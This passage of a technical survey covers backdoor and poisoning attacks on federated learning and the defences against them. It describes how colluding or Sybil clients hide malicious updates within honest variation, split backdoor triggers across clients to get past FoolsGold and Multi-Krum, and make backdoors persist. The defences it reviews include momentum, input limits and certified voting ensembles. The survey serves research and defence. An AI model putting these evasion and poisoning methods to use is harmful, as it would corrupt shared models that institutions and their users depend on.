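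The three clients also don't need to exchange messages while training. The compromised clients in Yin and colleagues' work trained on data mislabelled in the same way. An attacker can hand out such data once, before training, and the resulting updates will tend to be similar.

### Hiding within honest variation

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that this weakness was serious in practice. They argued that attackers did not need to make large changes or know everyone's data, although earlier research had assumed both. Malicious clients could coordinate small changes that stayed within the normal variation between honest updates. With 20% of clients corrupt, the attack reduced the accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50%. The same share was enough to plant backdoors in digit and photograph classifiers without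 hurting their accuracy. According to Baruch and colleagues, no defence at the time detected the attack.

One round of such an attack achieves little, but the model accumulates the changes over hundreds of rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule that forgets earlier rounds can fully prevent this. Even with unlimited training time, there are problems on which its error remains at least of the order of

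$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious fraction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest updates and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Doubling the honest standard deviation therefore quadruples this floor. The result covers Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for each client to send a running average of its updates, known as *momentum*, instead of only the latest one. Suppose a malicious client shifts each update by half an honest standard deviation, too little to notice in one round. Averaging over 100 independent rounds makes the honest noise ten times smaller, so the same shift is then five standard deviations. They proved that momentum works with any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness. They also proposed a rule called *centred clipping*, which shortens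 updates that lie too far from a central estimate. Without momentum, even centred clipping lost considerable accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack of Baruch and colleagues.

Momentum helps only if the same clients return often and keep their identities. If the attacker can control a different set of clients in each round, the error floor applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is realistic for twenty hospitals. But a phone in a very large pool may be chosen too rarely to build up a useful average. The researchers prove guarantees about the model's overall loss and leave backdoors as an open problem.

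Malicious updates are harder to detect by distance in large models because noise across many parameters puts even honest updates far apart. If honest updates have independent noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, two of them typically lie $\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma$ apart. A malicious update without any noise, at distance $D$ from the true gradient, typically lies only $\sqrt{D^2 + d\sigma^2}$ from an honest one. Up to $D = \sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, it is therefore at least as close to the honest updates as they are to each other. With a million parameters, that is an error of $1{,}000\,\sigma$, while the average of 100 honest updates has an error of only about $100\,\sigma$. Rules that treat each parameter separately have a related problem, since small shifts in many parameters add up to a large total shift. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees*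 (2022) reports that when the only assumption is a limit on the honest covariance, the error of the median and trimmed mean can be $\sqrt{d}$ times the best attainable, a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters. Better estimators exist, but Karimireddy and colleagues objected that many of them need computation that grows with the square of $d$.

### FoolsGold

All the rules so far require a majority of honest clients, or at least of honest weight. Fung and colleagues considered this unrealistic where an attacker can create as many Sybils as it likes. Their defence, *FoolsGold*, uses the attacker's numbers against it. Sybils that pursue one aim push the model in similar directions, while honest clients with different data push it in different ones. The server therefore reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other:

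1. It adds up all the updates that each client $i$ has sent so far, which gives a history $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$. Random variation between rounds partly cancels in this sum, while a constant aim accumulates.
2. For each pair of clients, it computes the *cosine similarity* $c_{ij}$ of their histories, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Lengths don't matter, so Sybils can't escape by rescaling their updates. Parameters in the output layer with more influence on predictions count for more.
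3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This correction, which Fung and colleagues call *pardoning*, protects an honest client that somewhat resembles a Sybil, because the Sybil resembles its fellow Sybils even more.
4. It sets the client's weight to $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, using the corrected similarities, and rescales all weights so that the largest is 1.
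5. It replaces each weight with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, cut off at 0 and 1, where $\kappa$ is a setting that was 1 in the experiments. This pushes most weights to one extreme or the other.
6. It multiplies each client's current update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other. Honest client C has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them, and honest client D has a similarity of 0 to everyone. Each Sybil starts with a weight of 0.02, which step 5 reduces to 0. C's similarity falls to $0.5 \times 0.5/0.98 \approx 0.26$ after the correction, so its weight is 0.74, which step 5 raises to 1. Without the correction, C would end with a weight of 0.5. D keeps its full weight.

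Step 5 is necessary because even tiny weights can add up across many Sybils. A thousand Sybils with a weight of 0.02 each would have as much influence as twenty honest clients. When Fung and colleagues tested 990 Sybils against ten honest clients, FoolsGold stopped the attack with this step but not without it.

The researchers tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews, with 10 to 50 honest clients. In most runs, a single honest client held all the examples of a class, and the server compared only current updates, not the stored histories. Five Sybils tried to make the digit classifier mistake one digit for another. Across all possible pairs, their highest success rate was 2%. When the Sybils' data also included correctly labelled examples, their average success rate never exceeded 0.3%. Multi-Krum failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the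 clients, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of Sybils. FoolsGold still worked with nine Sybils and ten honest clients.

In a harder test, updates were computed from one example at a time and the Sybils' data was partly clean. FoolsGold stopped this attack only when it used the histories.

FoolsGold is poor at detecting a lone attacker, whose updates don't resemble any other client's. In a backdoor test with one malicious client, the attack failed, but FoolsGold wrongly penalised honest clients and accuracy dropped below 80%. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time, which neither method managed alone.

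Two Sybils can also lower their similarity by adding opposite noise to their updates, which cancels in the sum. This worked on the digit classifier when the server compared all parameters, but failed when it compared only the most influential tenth. Narrowing the comparison to 1% began to hurt accuracy, because honest clients then looked alike too. An attacker who knows the method can also have the Sybils hold back their poison whenever their similarity gets too high. In one such setting the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest client that held the targeted class, whereas under plain averaging slightly more than one is enough. FoolsGold thus makes an attack harder without ruling it out. Splitting a trigger into fragments creates a similar difficulty, because the compromised clients then learn from different data.

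Computation also limits FoolsGold, which compares every pair of clients, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Fifty clients form 1,225 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found FoolsGold much more resistant to Sybils than plain averaging on CIFAR-10, but criticised both this growth and the memory the method requires.

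### When honest clients hold different data

Most guarantees for Krum and the medians assume that honest clients have the same kind of data. In federated learning they usually don't, which lets an attacker shift the result further. In the example with three malicious clients, the honest values ranged from 0 to 6. If they had ranged from 2.7 to 3.3, malicious clients at the same relative position, now 3.2, would have moved Krum's result by 0.2 instead of 2, because the output of every rule scales with the data.

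The formal bounds have the same property. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) studies a variant of Krum that tolerates any malicious minority. The squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most

$$6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the variance between honest updates. For four malicious clients in twenty the factor is 8, so the result can be off by 2.8 times the typical honest deviation. By the bound that Pillutla and colleagues use, the geometric median in the same situation can be off by up to 2.7 times the *largest* honest deviation. If hospitals with different scanners and patients send very different updates, neither figure offers much protection.

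Robust averaging can do damage even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which each honest client sends either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but with an odd number of clients the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. They also trained a digit classifier on unbalanced data, with half the examples from one class, a quarter from the next and so on. Krum and both kinds of median learned only the two most common of the ten classes, because they treated updates from rare classes as outliers.

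Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum removed honest clients and kept Sybils when each honest client held data for a single digit, because the honest clients' updates lay far apart while the Sybils' updates lay close together. An operator who loosens the filter to protect unusual honest clients also lets in malicious clients that deviate just as much.

Momentum solves only part of this problem. It averages out the noise from each client's random choice of examples, but a children's hospital's updates will still differ from the others in every round because its data is different. If the server receives only updates, this honest difference can be hard to distinguish from a sustained attack.

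FoolsGold, by contrast, relies on honest clients differing from one another. Its convergence proof assumes that the ideal updates of any two honest clients have a similarity below about 0.38 at the setting used in the experiments. If all clients held the same kind of data, their ideal updates would be identical, with a similarity of 1. In tests on digits and faces, Fung and colleagues nevertheless kept the attack's success below 1% even when every honest client held a uniform sample of all classes. They attribute this to the random choice of examples, which made the honest updates differ. But these runs did not use the stored histories, which would average out that randomness over many rounds, so the result is weaker evidence for the complete method than for the simplified one.

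Distance rules suit honest clients with similar data, and similarity checks suit those with different data. The server therefore needs to know how similar its honest clients' data is before it can choose a defence, but it cannot inspect that data. Researchers still use the older rules as baselines. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) proposes a blockchain-based defence and compares it with plain averaging, Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan, which builds on Krum.

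## Splitting a trigger among clients, 2020 to 2025

FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, so it works best when all the attacker's clients learn the same thing. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a *distributed backdoor attack*, which makes these clients learn different things by splitting the trigger among them. Each compromised client adds only its own piece of the trigger to its poisoned samples, and all of them use the same false label. The attacker uses the complete trigger only after training.

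The model might respond to a whole pattern that was never in its training data because the effects of the pieces add up. Suppose that a handwritten 4 scores ten points higher as a 4 than as a 2, and that the model has learned to add three points to the score for 2 for each piece present. With one piece, 4 still leads by seven points, but with all four, 2 leads by two. Real networks don't add up evidence this neatly, but Xie and colleagues show a digit that their poisoned model classified as a 4 when it carried any single piece and as a 2 when it carried all four.

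### The experiments of 2020

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on about 1.8 million loan records and on the image sets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They divided the loans by state among 51 clients and spread each image set unevenly over 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In the image tasks, four compromised clients each held a quarter of the trigger, a pattern of white bars. In the loan task, three compromised clients each altered two fields that normally have little influence on the prediction.

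The baseline was a single attacker with the complete trigger. It followed Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018). *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* introduced *model replacement*, in which a compromised client enlarges its update so much that the backdoor survives averaging. This exploits the weakness that Blanchard and colleagues had proved for every fixed weighted sum. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, model replacement needed eight compromised participants to make the backdoor work half the time, while ordinary data poisoning needed 400.

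Xie and colleagues used two schedules. In the first, which Nguyen and colleagues would call a *continuous* attack, every attacker took part in every round, and randomly chosen honest clients filled the remaining places. In the second, each attacker submitted one enlarged update, and only honest clients trained after all the attackers had done so.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the four clients and the single attacker nearly the same total number of trigger pixels. This let the four clients poison about four times as many samples, and they also submitted four updates for every one from the single attacker. In a controlled comparison in 2026, these extra resources explained most of the advantage that the paper reports.

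The researchers claim that the split attack is stronger, more persistent and stealthier than a single attacker's. They base the claim of strength on the continuous schedule, where the split attack had the higher success rate on all four datasets. It also had the higher rate on the image datasets when they split a four-letter logo instead of the bars. They tested persistence using the schedule with enlarged updates. Fifty rounds after the attack on MNIST, the split trigger still worked on 89% of inputs, compared with 21% for the single attacker's trigger.

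In an appendix, Xie and colleagues gave the single attacker as many turns as the split attack, with correspondingly less poison in each. When they poisoned a smaller share of each batch, the split attack did better on loans and MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. When they shrank the attacker's dataset instead, the split backdoor lasted longer on all three image sets. They considered the first version not entirely fair because one client attacks several times while each client in the split attack does so only once, but it is the more relevant comparison for an attacker who controls just one client.

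### Did splitting make the updates less conspicuous?

The evidence that splitting a trigger is stealthy comes mainly from tests against FoolsGold and the geometric median, again with every attacker present in every round. Xie and colleagues measured how far the malicious updates lay from the geometric median and the weight FoolsGold gave them, where 1 is full weight for one client.

| Dataset | Distance, each split client | Distance, single attacker | FoolsGold weight, split clients together | FoolsGold weight, single attacker |
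|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.71–0.75 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 1.03–1.48 | 2.57 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 148–175 | 196 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43–397 | 431 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

The distances partly support the claim. Each split client's update was closer to the median than the single attacker's was, and the geometric median gives closer updates more weight. On Tiny ImageNet, the single attacker failed for at least 80 rounds while the split attack succeeded. The difference on the loan data is small, though, given that the distances there varied by about 0.5 between measurements.

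The FoolsGold results are much weaker evidence. At round 30 on MNIST, the split attack had a success rate of 91.55% and the single attacker 2.91%. However, FoolsGold had given full weight to the single attacker and practically full weight to each of the four split clients. The split attack did better because its four clients had a larger total weight, as Xie and colleagues explain. They did not test four clients that share one complete trigger, which is the case FoolsGold was built to catch.

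Multi-Krum and Bulyan, two stricter rules that discard outlying updates instead of reducing their weight, did better. The single attacker failed against both on every dataset. The split attack got past Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but got past Bulyan only on CIFAR-10. The split attack also evaded FoolsGold and the geometric median more easily on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet when honest clients held more varied data, as expected, since such data causes trouble for robust rules in general.

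No single experiment in the paper shows both persistence and stealth. The 89% on MNIST came from enlarged updates, which the researchers left out of the tests against FoolsGold and the geometric median because larger updates are easier to detect.

### What later attacks divide

Lian and colleagues examined nineteen studies of attacks that several clients carry out together, including the one from 2020. Fourteen of them split a trigger in some form.

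Several successors give the clients overlapping pieces. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave fourteen clients one combination each, using every combination of the four pieces except none and all ($2^4 - 2 = 14$). Poisoned samples then carry two pieces on average instead of one. They argue that the model learns how the pieces go together and that its training data is closer to the complete trigger used later.

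Another scheme, SSRDBA, uses an idea from secret sharing. When the trigger is split into four pieces arranged in a circle, each of four clients holds two neighbouring pieces, so any three clients together hold the complete trigger. In general, with $n$ clients, $n$ pieces and $m$ neighbouring pieces per client, any $n - m + 1$ clients are enough, because a piece is missing only if all $m$ clients that hold it are missing.

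Other attacks split triggers in data other than photographs. When each training example is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, the trigger can be a small pattern of nodes and links, and each client inserts a different part of it. *Time Bandits* (2024) covers streams of events, where each malicious device poisons a different slice of time. In both cases, a check for the complete pattern in one client's data would not find it.

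Clients can also have different roles. In the shadow backdoor attack, they use the trigger at different intensities. In two other attacks, each client trains the model to associate its own trigger with its own false label, so the model ends up with several backdoors.

A final group of attacks coordinates the updates that clients send, with or without a split trigger. According to Lian and colleagues, some published schemes preserve the sum of the malicious updates while making each one less conspicuous. Plain averaging with equal weights uses the malicious updates $u_1, \dots, u_k$ only through their sum $\sum_i u_i$, so any other $k$ updates with the same sum produce the same model. The attacker can therefore change the individual $u_i$ that a per-update check scores, but this does not affect a check on the aggregate or on the resulting model's behavior.

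This argument assumes that the server averages all the malicious updates. If it rejects one, the others no longer add up to the intended total, and a median does not depend on the sum. Under secure aggregation, the attacker doesn't need to disguise individual updates because the server cannot read them. Checks on the aggregate don't identify the responsible clients, and Lian and colleagues add that they reduce accuracy or require something trusted, such as a clean dataset. Researchers have hardly tested these checks against attacks that preserve the sum.

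### How a division can fail

Lian and colleagues distinguish four ways such an attack can go wrong: a piece may never reach training (coverage), a defender may notice the updates (detectability), the backdoor may fade (retention), or the attackers' aims may conflict (interference).

The continuous experiments of 2020 avoided the coverage problem by putting every attacker into every round. A server that draws ten of 100 clients at random would put four particular clients into the same round only about once in 18,700 rounds. The pieces of the trigger can arrive in different rounds, but all of them must reach the server. Over 20 rounds, a given client has a 12% chance of never being drawn, so the chance that at least one of four pieces never reaches the server is about 40%. With the overlapping shares of SSRDBA, that chance falls to about 5%.

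Lian and colleagues report that BackFed, a 2025 benchmark of federated backdoors, found the split attack weak when clients were selected at random and attributed this to attackers no longer taking part together. In *Time Bandits*, the backdoor could disappear if the server selected attackers only early in training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also criticised forced selection as unrealistic and had each malicious client submit one update. Their attack still needs all fourteen clients to get a turn, and their paper does not report how many attackers each round contained.

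Coverage is even harder to achieve without a central server. In *decentralised* federated learning, clients exchange models only with their neighbours in a network, and each client does its own averaging. *DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) placed ten attackers among 40 clients and found that a split trigger was considerably less successful when the attackers were unevenly distributed, because each piece of the trigger loses influence as it passes through successive honest clients. With the same number of poisoned pixels, the plain split did worse than the attack with a complete trigger, the reverse of the 2020 result. Grouping nearby attackers and giving each group a full set of pieces beat both other attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which fits the explanation that distant clients had been missing pieces.

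An attack that solves one problem may still have the others. Splitting a trigger or coordinating updates is meant to make each client less noticeable, but one such scheme was tested only with all four attackers present in every round of ten clients, so the results don't show how well it works when some attackers are missing. An overlapping trigger makes missing clients less of a problem but doesn't by itself get an update past a filter.

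Retention is the problem with the most published numbers, but they come from very different schedules. In the table below, the figures for two further attacks, SATA and CoBA, come from the survey by Lian and colleagues. SATA trains each client to associate the other pieces of the trigger with its own, and CoBA combines a common trigger with coordinated updates. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested on photographs of German traffic signs.

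| Attack | Poisoning schedule | Honest rounds afterwards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attacker, in Xie and colleagues | One enlarged update | 50 | 21% on MNIST |
| Four separate pieces, in Xie and colleagues | One enlarged update from each of 4 clients | 50 | 89% on MNIST |
| Four separate pieces, in Liu, Zhang and colleagues | One enlarged update from each of 4 clients | 120 | 64.6% on MNIST, 70.7% on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on traffic signs |
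| Fourteen combinations, in Liu, Zhang and colleagues | One enlarged update from each of 14 clients | 120 | 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10, 57.8% on traffic signs |
| SATA | 200 rounds, with 5 of 50 clients compromised and random selection | 100 | 86.7% on CIFAR-10, best of three runs |
| CoBA | Random selection, with 20% of clients compromised | 100 | Above 60% |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues' combinations of trigger pieces look far more durable than separate pieces, especially on traffic signs. The researchers matched the total number of poisoned pixels, but their attack had fourteen updates and the older one only four. To test the effect of this, they also spread the separate pieces over fourteen rounds, once with four clients and once with fourteen. More rounds made the backdoor last longer, while more clients had no consistent effect. The combinations brought a further gain, so they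 probably do help, but by less than the difference in the table.

Twelve of the nineteen studies report no period of purely honest training after the attack. A high success rate while poisoning continues shows only that the attacker can keep renewing the backdoor. Lian and colleagues found that none of the other seven studies compared its attack, on the same schedule, with methods designed to make a single client's backdoor last. It is therefore unclear whether an attacker needs several clients to make a backdoor persist.

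Interference arises mainly when clients train the model on different triggers with different false labels, because one model has to learn all of them along with its ordinary task. Clients that stop cooperating can also cause interference. Measuring the loss requires giving the same attackers a single target and comparing the results, which researchers have rarely done.

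## Input checks and voting ensembles, 2021 to 2023

The defences described so far look for suspicious updates, which are harder to find when an attacker divides the poison. Another approach limits how much any one owner, suspected or not, can change the outcome. The server can require every hidden input to stay within a fixed limit, or keep the owners' models separate and combine their predictions by vote.

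### Limits on hidden inputs

Secure aggregation hides each update, so the server can't scale down one that is too large. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) extends secure aggregation so that the server can check each client's update against a limit, such as a maximum for every entry. Li, one of the designers, explains in a talk on the protocol that the client supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*. This proof shows the server that the hidden numbers meet the limit and reveals nothing else about them.

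In the version published in 2023, Bell and colleagues report that a client needs less than 80 seconds of computation for an update with 250,000 entries. A model with a million parameters has four times as many, so computation time matters for phones. According to *Armadillo* (2025), a later protocol of the same kind, the variant called ACORN-detect lets the server detect a cheating client but doesn't guarantee that the server still gets a sum from that round.

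A limit does stop the crudest attacks. In an earlier example, nine honest clients sent 3 and a tenth sent −77, which dragged the average down to −5. If the server accepts only values from −5 to 5, the tenth client can do no worse than send −5, and the average is 2.2. But if $k$ of the ten clients are compromised, the average becomes

$$\frac{3(10-k) - 5k}{10} = 3 - 0.8k,$$

so four of them can push it to −0.2, and all four can prove that they obeyed the limit. More generally, if no update may be longer than $C$, then $k$ clients pushing in the same direction can add a vector of length $kC$ to the sum. An attack that needs a total push of length $S$ therefore needs at least $S/C$ clients. The operator can raise that number by lowering $C$, but only until the limit starts to exclude honest clients with unusual data. The limit also has to cover the update after weighting, since clients report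 their own example counts.

Private joint training has no updates to limit, so a check has to examine the hidden datasets. HOLMES, a protocol from 2023, tests the distribution of an owner's data. Any such test has to allow some honest variation, and this allowance adds up across owners in the same way. In the hospital example, one hospital could hide about 30 mislabelled scans among 5,000 without failing the test, so ten hospitals could hide about 300. An attacker who knows what the test measures may be able to hide more. If the test compares how often each diagnosis occurs, the attacker can remove a correctly labelled scan for each poisoned scan it adds with the same label, which leaves the frequencies unchanged.

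Some checks verify only that the submitted values are consistent with each other. In *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, Panth and Nigam (2026) have each bank send a tag computed from its masked update and a random challenge. The server compares the sum of the tags with the sum of the updates. Panth and Nigam calculate that an inconsistent update would pass with a probability of about 5 in $10^{20}$, but state that the tags do not detect malicious updates. A bank that trains on poisoned transactions and computes its tag correctly will always pass.

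Input checks can also fail when a server that runs them is malicious. Su, Bangalore and colleagues point out in *SCIF* that, in this case, several earlier protocols, including Prio and Elsa, mainly protect privacy and no longer guarantee that the inputs are valid.

### One vote per owner

Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022), in *SafeNet*, began by showing how little protection private joint training offers. Twenty owners trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and one of them contributed 100 poisoned samples. The backdoor worked every time. They concluded that training one model on everyone's data throws away a useful fact, namely that the attacker controls only some of the owners. SafeNet makes use of it as follows:

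1. Each owner sets aside a tenth of its data for validation, trains its own model on the rest, and secret-shares both the model and the validation data among the servers.
2. The servers combine the validation data and measure every model's accuracy on it, without seeing the models or the data. They exclude models below an agreed threshold.
3. When a user submits an input, the servers run every remaining model on it, count the votes for each label, and return the label with the most votes.

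The threshold removes inaccurate models but won't reliably remove a backdoored one, because an attacker can also train on clean data to keep accuracy high. Protection against backdoors therefore comes from the vote.

Suppose the models cast $v_y$ votes for the winning label $y$ and $v_z$ for the runner-up $z$. A compromised owner has one vote, and the most harm it can do is to switch that vote from $y$ to $z$, which narrows the gap by two. With $k$ compromised owners, $y$ is certain to stay ahead if

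$$v_y - k > v_z + k, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k < \frac{v_y - v_z}{2}.$$

Suppose 20 hospital models classify a scan, 13 as healthy and 7 as diseased. Two compromised hospitals could at most narrow the vote to 11 to 9, however much poisoned data they hold. Three could force a tie, and four could reverse the result to 9 to 11.

| Vote among 20 models | Compromised owners that cannot change the result | Owners needed for a tie | Owners needed to reverse it |
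|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 0 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 16 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 13 to 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 to 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With more than two labels, the defender benefits when the losing votes are split. If the seven dissenting models had split 4 to 3 between two diseases, the winning label's lead over the runner-up would be 9 votes, and four compromised hospitals could not change the result.

The guarantee also applies when a defender sees only votes that an attack may already have changed. If the count is 13 to 7 and at most two hospitals are compromised, correcting their models could change at most two votes, so an entirely honest ensemble would have given the same answer. The defender does not need to know which hospitals are compromised.

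The vote gives a separate guarantee, called a *certificate*, for each input, including one that carries a trigger, whereas robust learning only limits a model's average error. The certificate only guarantees that the attacker has not changed the answer, so if most of the honest models are wrong about a scan, the certified diagnosis is wrong too.

Chaudhari and colleagues also derive how accurate the vote should be. Let each honest model be wrong with probability at most $p$, let the errors be independent, and let $k$ of $m$ owners be compromised. In the worst case, all $k$ compromised models vote for the wrong label, and about $(m-k)p$ honest models join them. These wrong votes stay below half as long as

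$$k < \frac{m(1-2p)}{2(1-p)}.$$

With twenty owners and models that are wrong 20% of the time, the vote can tolerate seven compromised owners, or three if the error rate is 40%. The assumption that the models make errors independently is weak, because models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

An attacker could also exploit the threshold in step 2, because compromised owners supply part of the validation data and could label it falsely to get honest models excluded. Chaudhari and colleagues calculate how much validation data is needed to prevent this. With ten owners, two of them compromised, and a threshold of 30%, they require at least 92 examples in total, or about ten per owner.

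### Why the attacker has to spread the poison

Voting changes what an attacker gains by spreading poisoned data across contributors. In pooled training, the 250 poisoned scans from the earlier example have the same effect whichever hospitals supply them. Under a vote, 250 poisoned scans in one hospital corrupt only one of the twenty models. The attacker has to poison data at enough hospitals to change the vote's outcome, and each of those hospitals' models has to learn the backdoor from its own few poisoned scans.

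The second condition is weaker than it looks. If the attacker divides the poisoned scans evenly among ten hospitals, each gets 25, which is 0.5% of its data. That share is twice as high as in the pooled training set, because data from honest hospitals no longer dilutes it. In general, the poisoned share of a compromised owner's data is $m/k$ times that of the pool. Whether 25 examples are enough depends on the attack, but so few would usually pass the per-owner check.

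An attacker who fully controls the hospitals doesn't need to limit the amount of poisoned data at each one. In SafeNet, each owner trains its own model, so a compromised owner can submit any model. The certificate already allows for this by treating every compromised vote as lost. It depends only on the number of compromised owners, not on how much poison they use or how a trigger is divided among them.

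### How well the vote held

Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with ordinary private training. In the tests below, one compromised owner used the same complete trigger in all its poisoned samples. Fashion is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

| Task | Owners | Accuracy, one joint model | Accuracy, SafeNet | Backdoor success, one joint model | Backdoor success, SafeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
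| Digits 1 and 7 | 20 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 0% |
| All ten digits | 20 | 89.1% | 88.7% | 100% | 4% |
| Fashion | 10 | 84.1% | 84.4% | 100% | 0% |

On the two-digit task, the backdoor still failed completely against SafeNet with nine of the twenty owners compromised. The researchers also calculated the results for an attacker who could choose a different set of compromised owners for every test image, which no real attacker can do, and SafeNet did about as well.

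SafeNet did less well against attacks without a trigger. When the attacker chose 100 clothing images that a model had classified correctly with high confidence, the joint model misclassified all of them as the attacker intended, and SafeNet misclassified none. When the attacker chose images that a model had classified with low confidence, SafeNet's failure rate was 32%. Some of those failures would have happened without the attack, because the attacker's target was the label that a model already ranked second.

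SafeNet's limits were clearer on CIFAR-10, whose images are harder to classify. Ten owners each retrained the last layer of a network that had already learned from a large public image collection. SafeNet reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 65% for fine-tuning on the combined data. But only 51.9% of the test images were both classified correctly and certified against one compromised owner, and only 39.8% against two. More than a third of SafeNet's correct answers therefore had no certified protection if two of the ten owners were compromised.

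SafeNet takes much less time and communication to train than a joint model, because owners do the heavy computation on their own unencrypted data. For one clothing classifier, training was 39 times faster than in an established four-server protocol and used 36 times less communication, assuming the joint model needed ten passes over the data. Predictions are slower, at 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers have to run every model. If the models differ only in their last layer, the servers can compute the shared layers once, which reduced the slowdown from a factor of about eight to 1.6. The shared layers must then come from a source the attacker has not tampered with, because a backdoor in them would affect every vote.

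### Votes by groups of clients

A phone may hold too little data to train a useful model alone, so *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) assigns each vote to a group of clients. The server draws many random groups of $g$ clients from the $n$ available, trains a separate model for each group by ordinary federated learning, and combines the models' predictions by vote. One compromised client can spoil the model of every group that contains it, so the certificate has to count the affected groups.

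With $k$ compromised clients, the share of possible groups that contain at least one of them is

$$q = 1 - \binom{n-k}{g} \Big/ \binom{n}{g}.$$

In the worst case, all these groups, a share $q$ of the total, switch their votes from the leading label to the runner-up. If $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the shares of groups that originally voted for each label, the leading label stays ahead as long as $p_y - p_z > 2q$. Cao, Jia and Gong prove that no better certificate is possible without assumptions about how the groups train.

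For example, with 1,000 clients, 20 of them compromised, and groups of ten, about 18.4% of groups contain a compromised client. The leading label needs a margin of more than 36.7 percentage points, or roughly 68% against 32% if only two labels receive votes. With groups of one, the required margin would be only four points, but each model would learn from a single client.

There are too many possible groups to train a model for each, so the server trains models for a sample of groups and estimates the shares from them. Using 500 models on MNIST, Cao, Jia and Gong obtained a *certified accuracy* of 88% with 20 compromised clients, meaning that 88% of test images were classified correctly and had a certificate that covered that many compromised clients. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero as soon as one client is compromised.

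The figure for the ensemble fell to zero at 61 compromised clients because of the sampling. Even if all 500 models agree, the paper's statistical test can establish only that at least 96.8% of all possible groups would agree, which guarantees a margin of 93.7 points. Sixty compromised clients can remove at most 92.6 points, but 61 can remove slightly more than the guaranteed margin. If the true shares were known, the server could certify a unanimous vote against up to 66 compromised clients.

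*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoided the estimate by using a fixed function of each client's user ID to assign the client to exactly one group. A compromised client can then spoil only one vote, and the rule for one model per owner applies again, with groups as the voters. With 1,000 clients divided into 500 groups and 100 clients compromised, the certified accuracy on MNIST was 81%. An image needed a lead of about 200 votes among the 500 models to count towards that figure.

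The certificate assumes that the 100 compromised clients land in 100 different groups, which is the worst case for the defender. It still needs a limit on their total number, because an attacker who can register thousands of Sybils will reach nearly every group, and then the vote offers no protection.

Using more groups strengthens the certificate but weakens each model. In tests by Cao, Zhang and colleagues, a single shared model was generally at least as accurate as the ensemble when few or no clients were malicious, but the ensemble was more accurate when more of them were. Clients do no extra work, since each trains for only one group, but whoever makes the predictions has to store and run up to 500 models.

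### Owners with little or unusual data

The main objection to voting is that it gives up much of the benefit of joint training, which is learning from data that no single owner has. As an extreme case, suppose each of ten owners holds images of only one digit. Every local model will learn to answer with its own digit, and every vote will end in a ten-way tie. Federated averaging can still train a usable model on data split this way.

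Chaudhari and colleagues tested their ensemble, SafeNet, by giving the owners of the clothing images increasingly different mixtures of classes. Accuracy fell as the mixtures diverged. The protection held up reasonably well until the most extreme setting, where it broke down and the models' average validation accuracy was 17%. The researchers argue that owners can discover this quickly, because SafeNet takes little compute to train and measures accuracy before anyone uses the ensemble. In such cases they advise against using SafeNet and suggest standard private training instead. Owners then avoid deploying a poor model but lose SafeNet's guarantee.

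Moderate differences between owners' data do less harm, and an ensemble can be much more accurate than its members. With handwriting from 100 people, each acting as one owner, the average local model was right 54% of the time and the ensemble's vote was right 79% of the time. Cao, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that small datasets are less of a problem than one might expect, at least for easy tasks. Their 500 models for handwritten digits trained on an average of about 120 images each. With 100 compromised clients, certified accuracy fell from 81% to about 74% when they distributed the digits unevenly. Handwritten digits are unusually easy to learn from a few examples, so these figures provide little evidence about medical scans.

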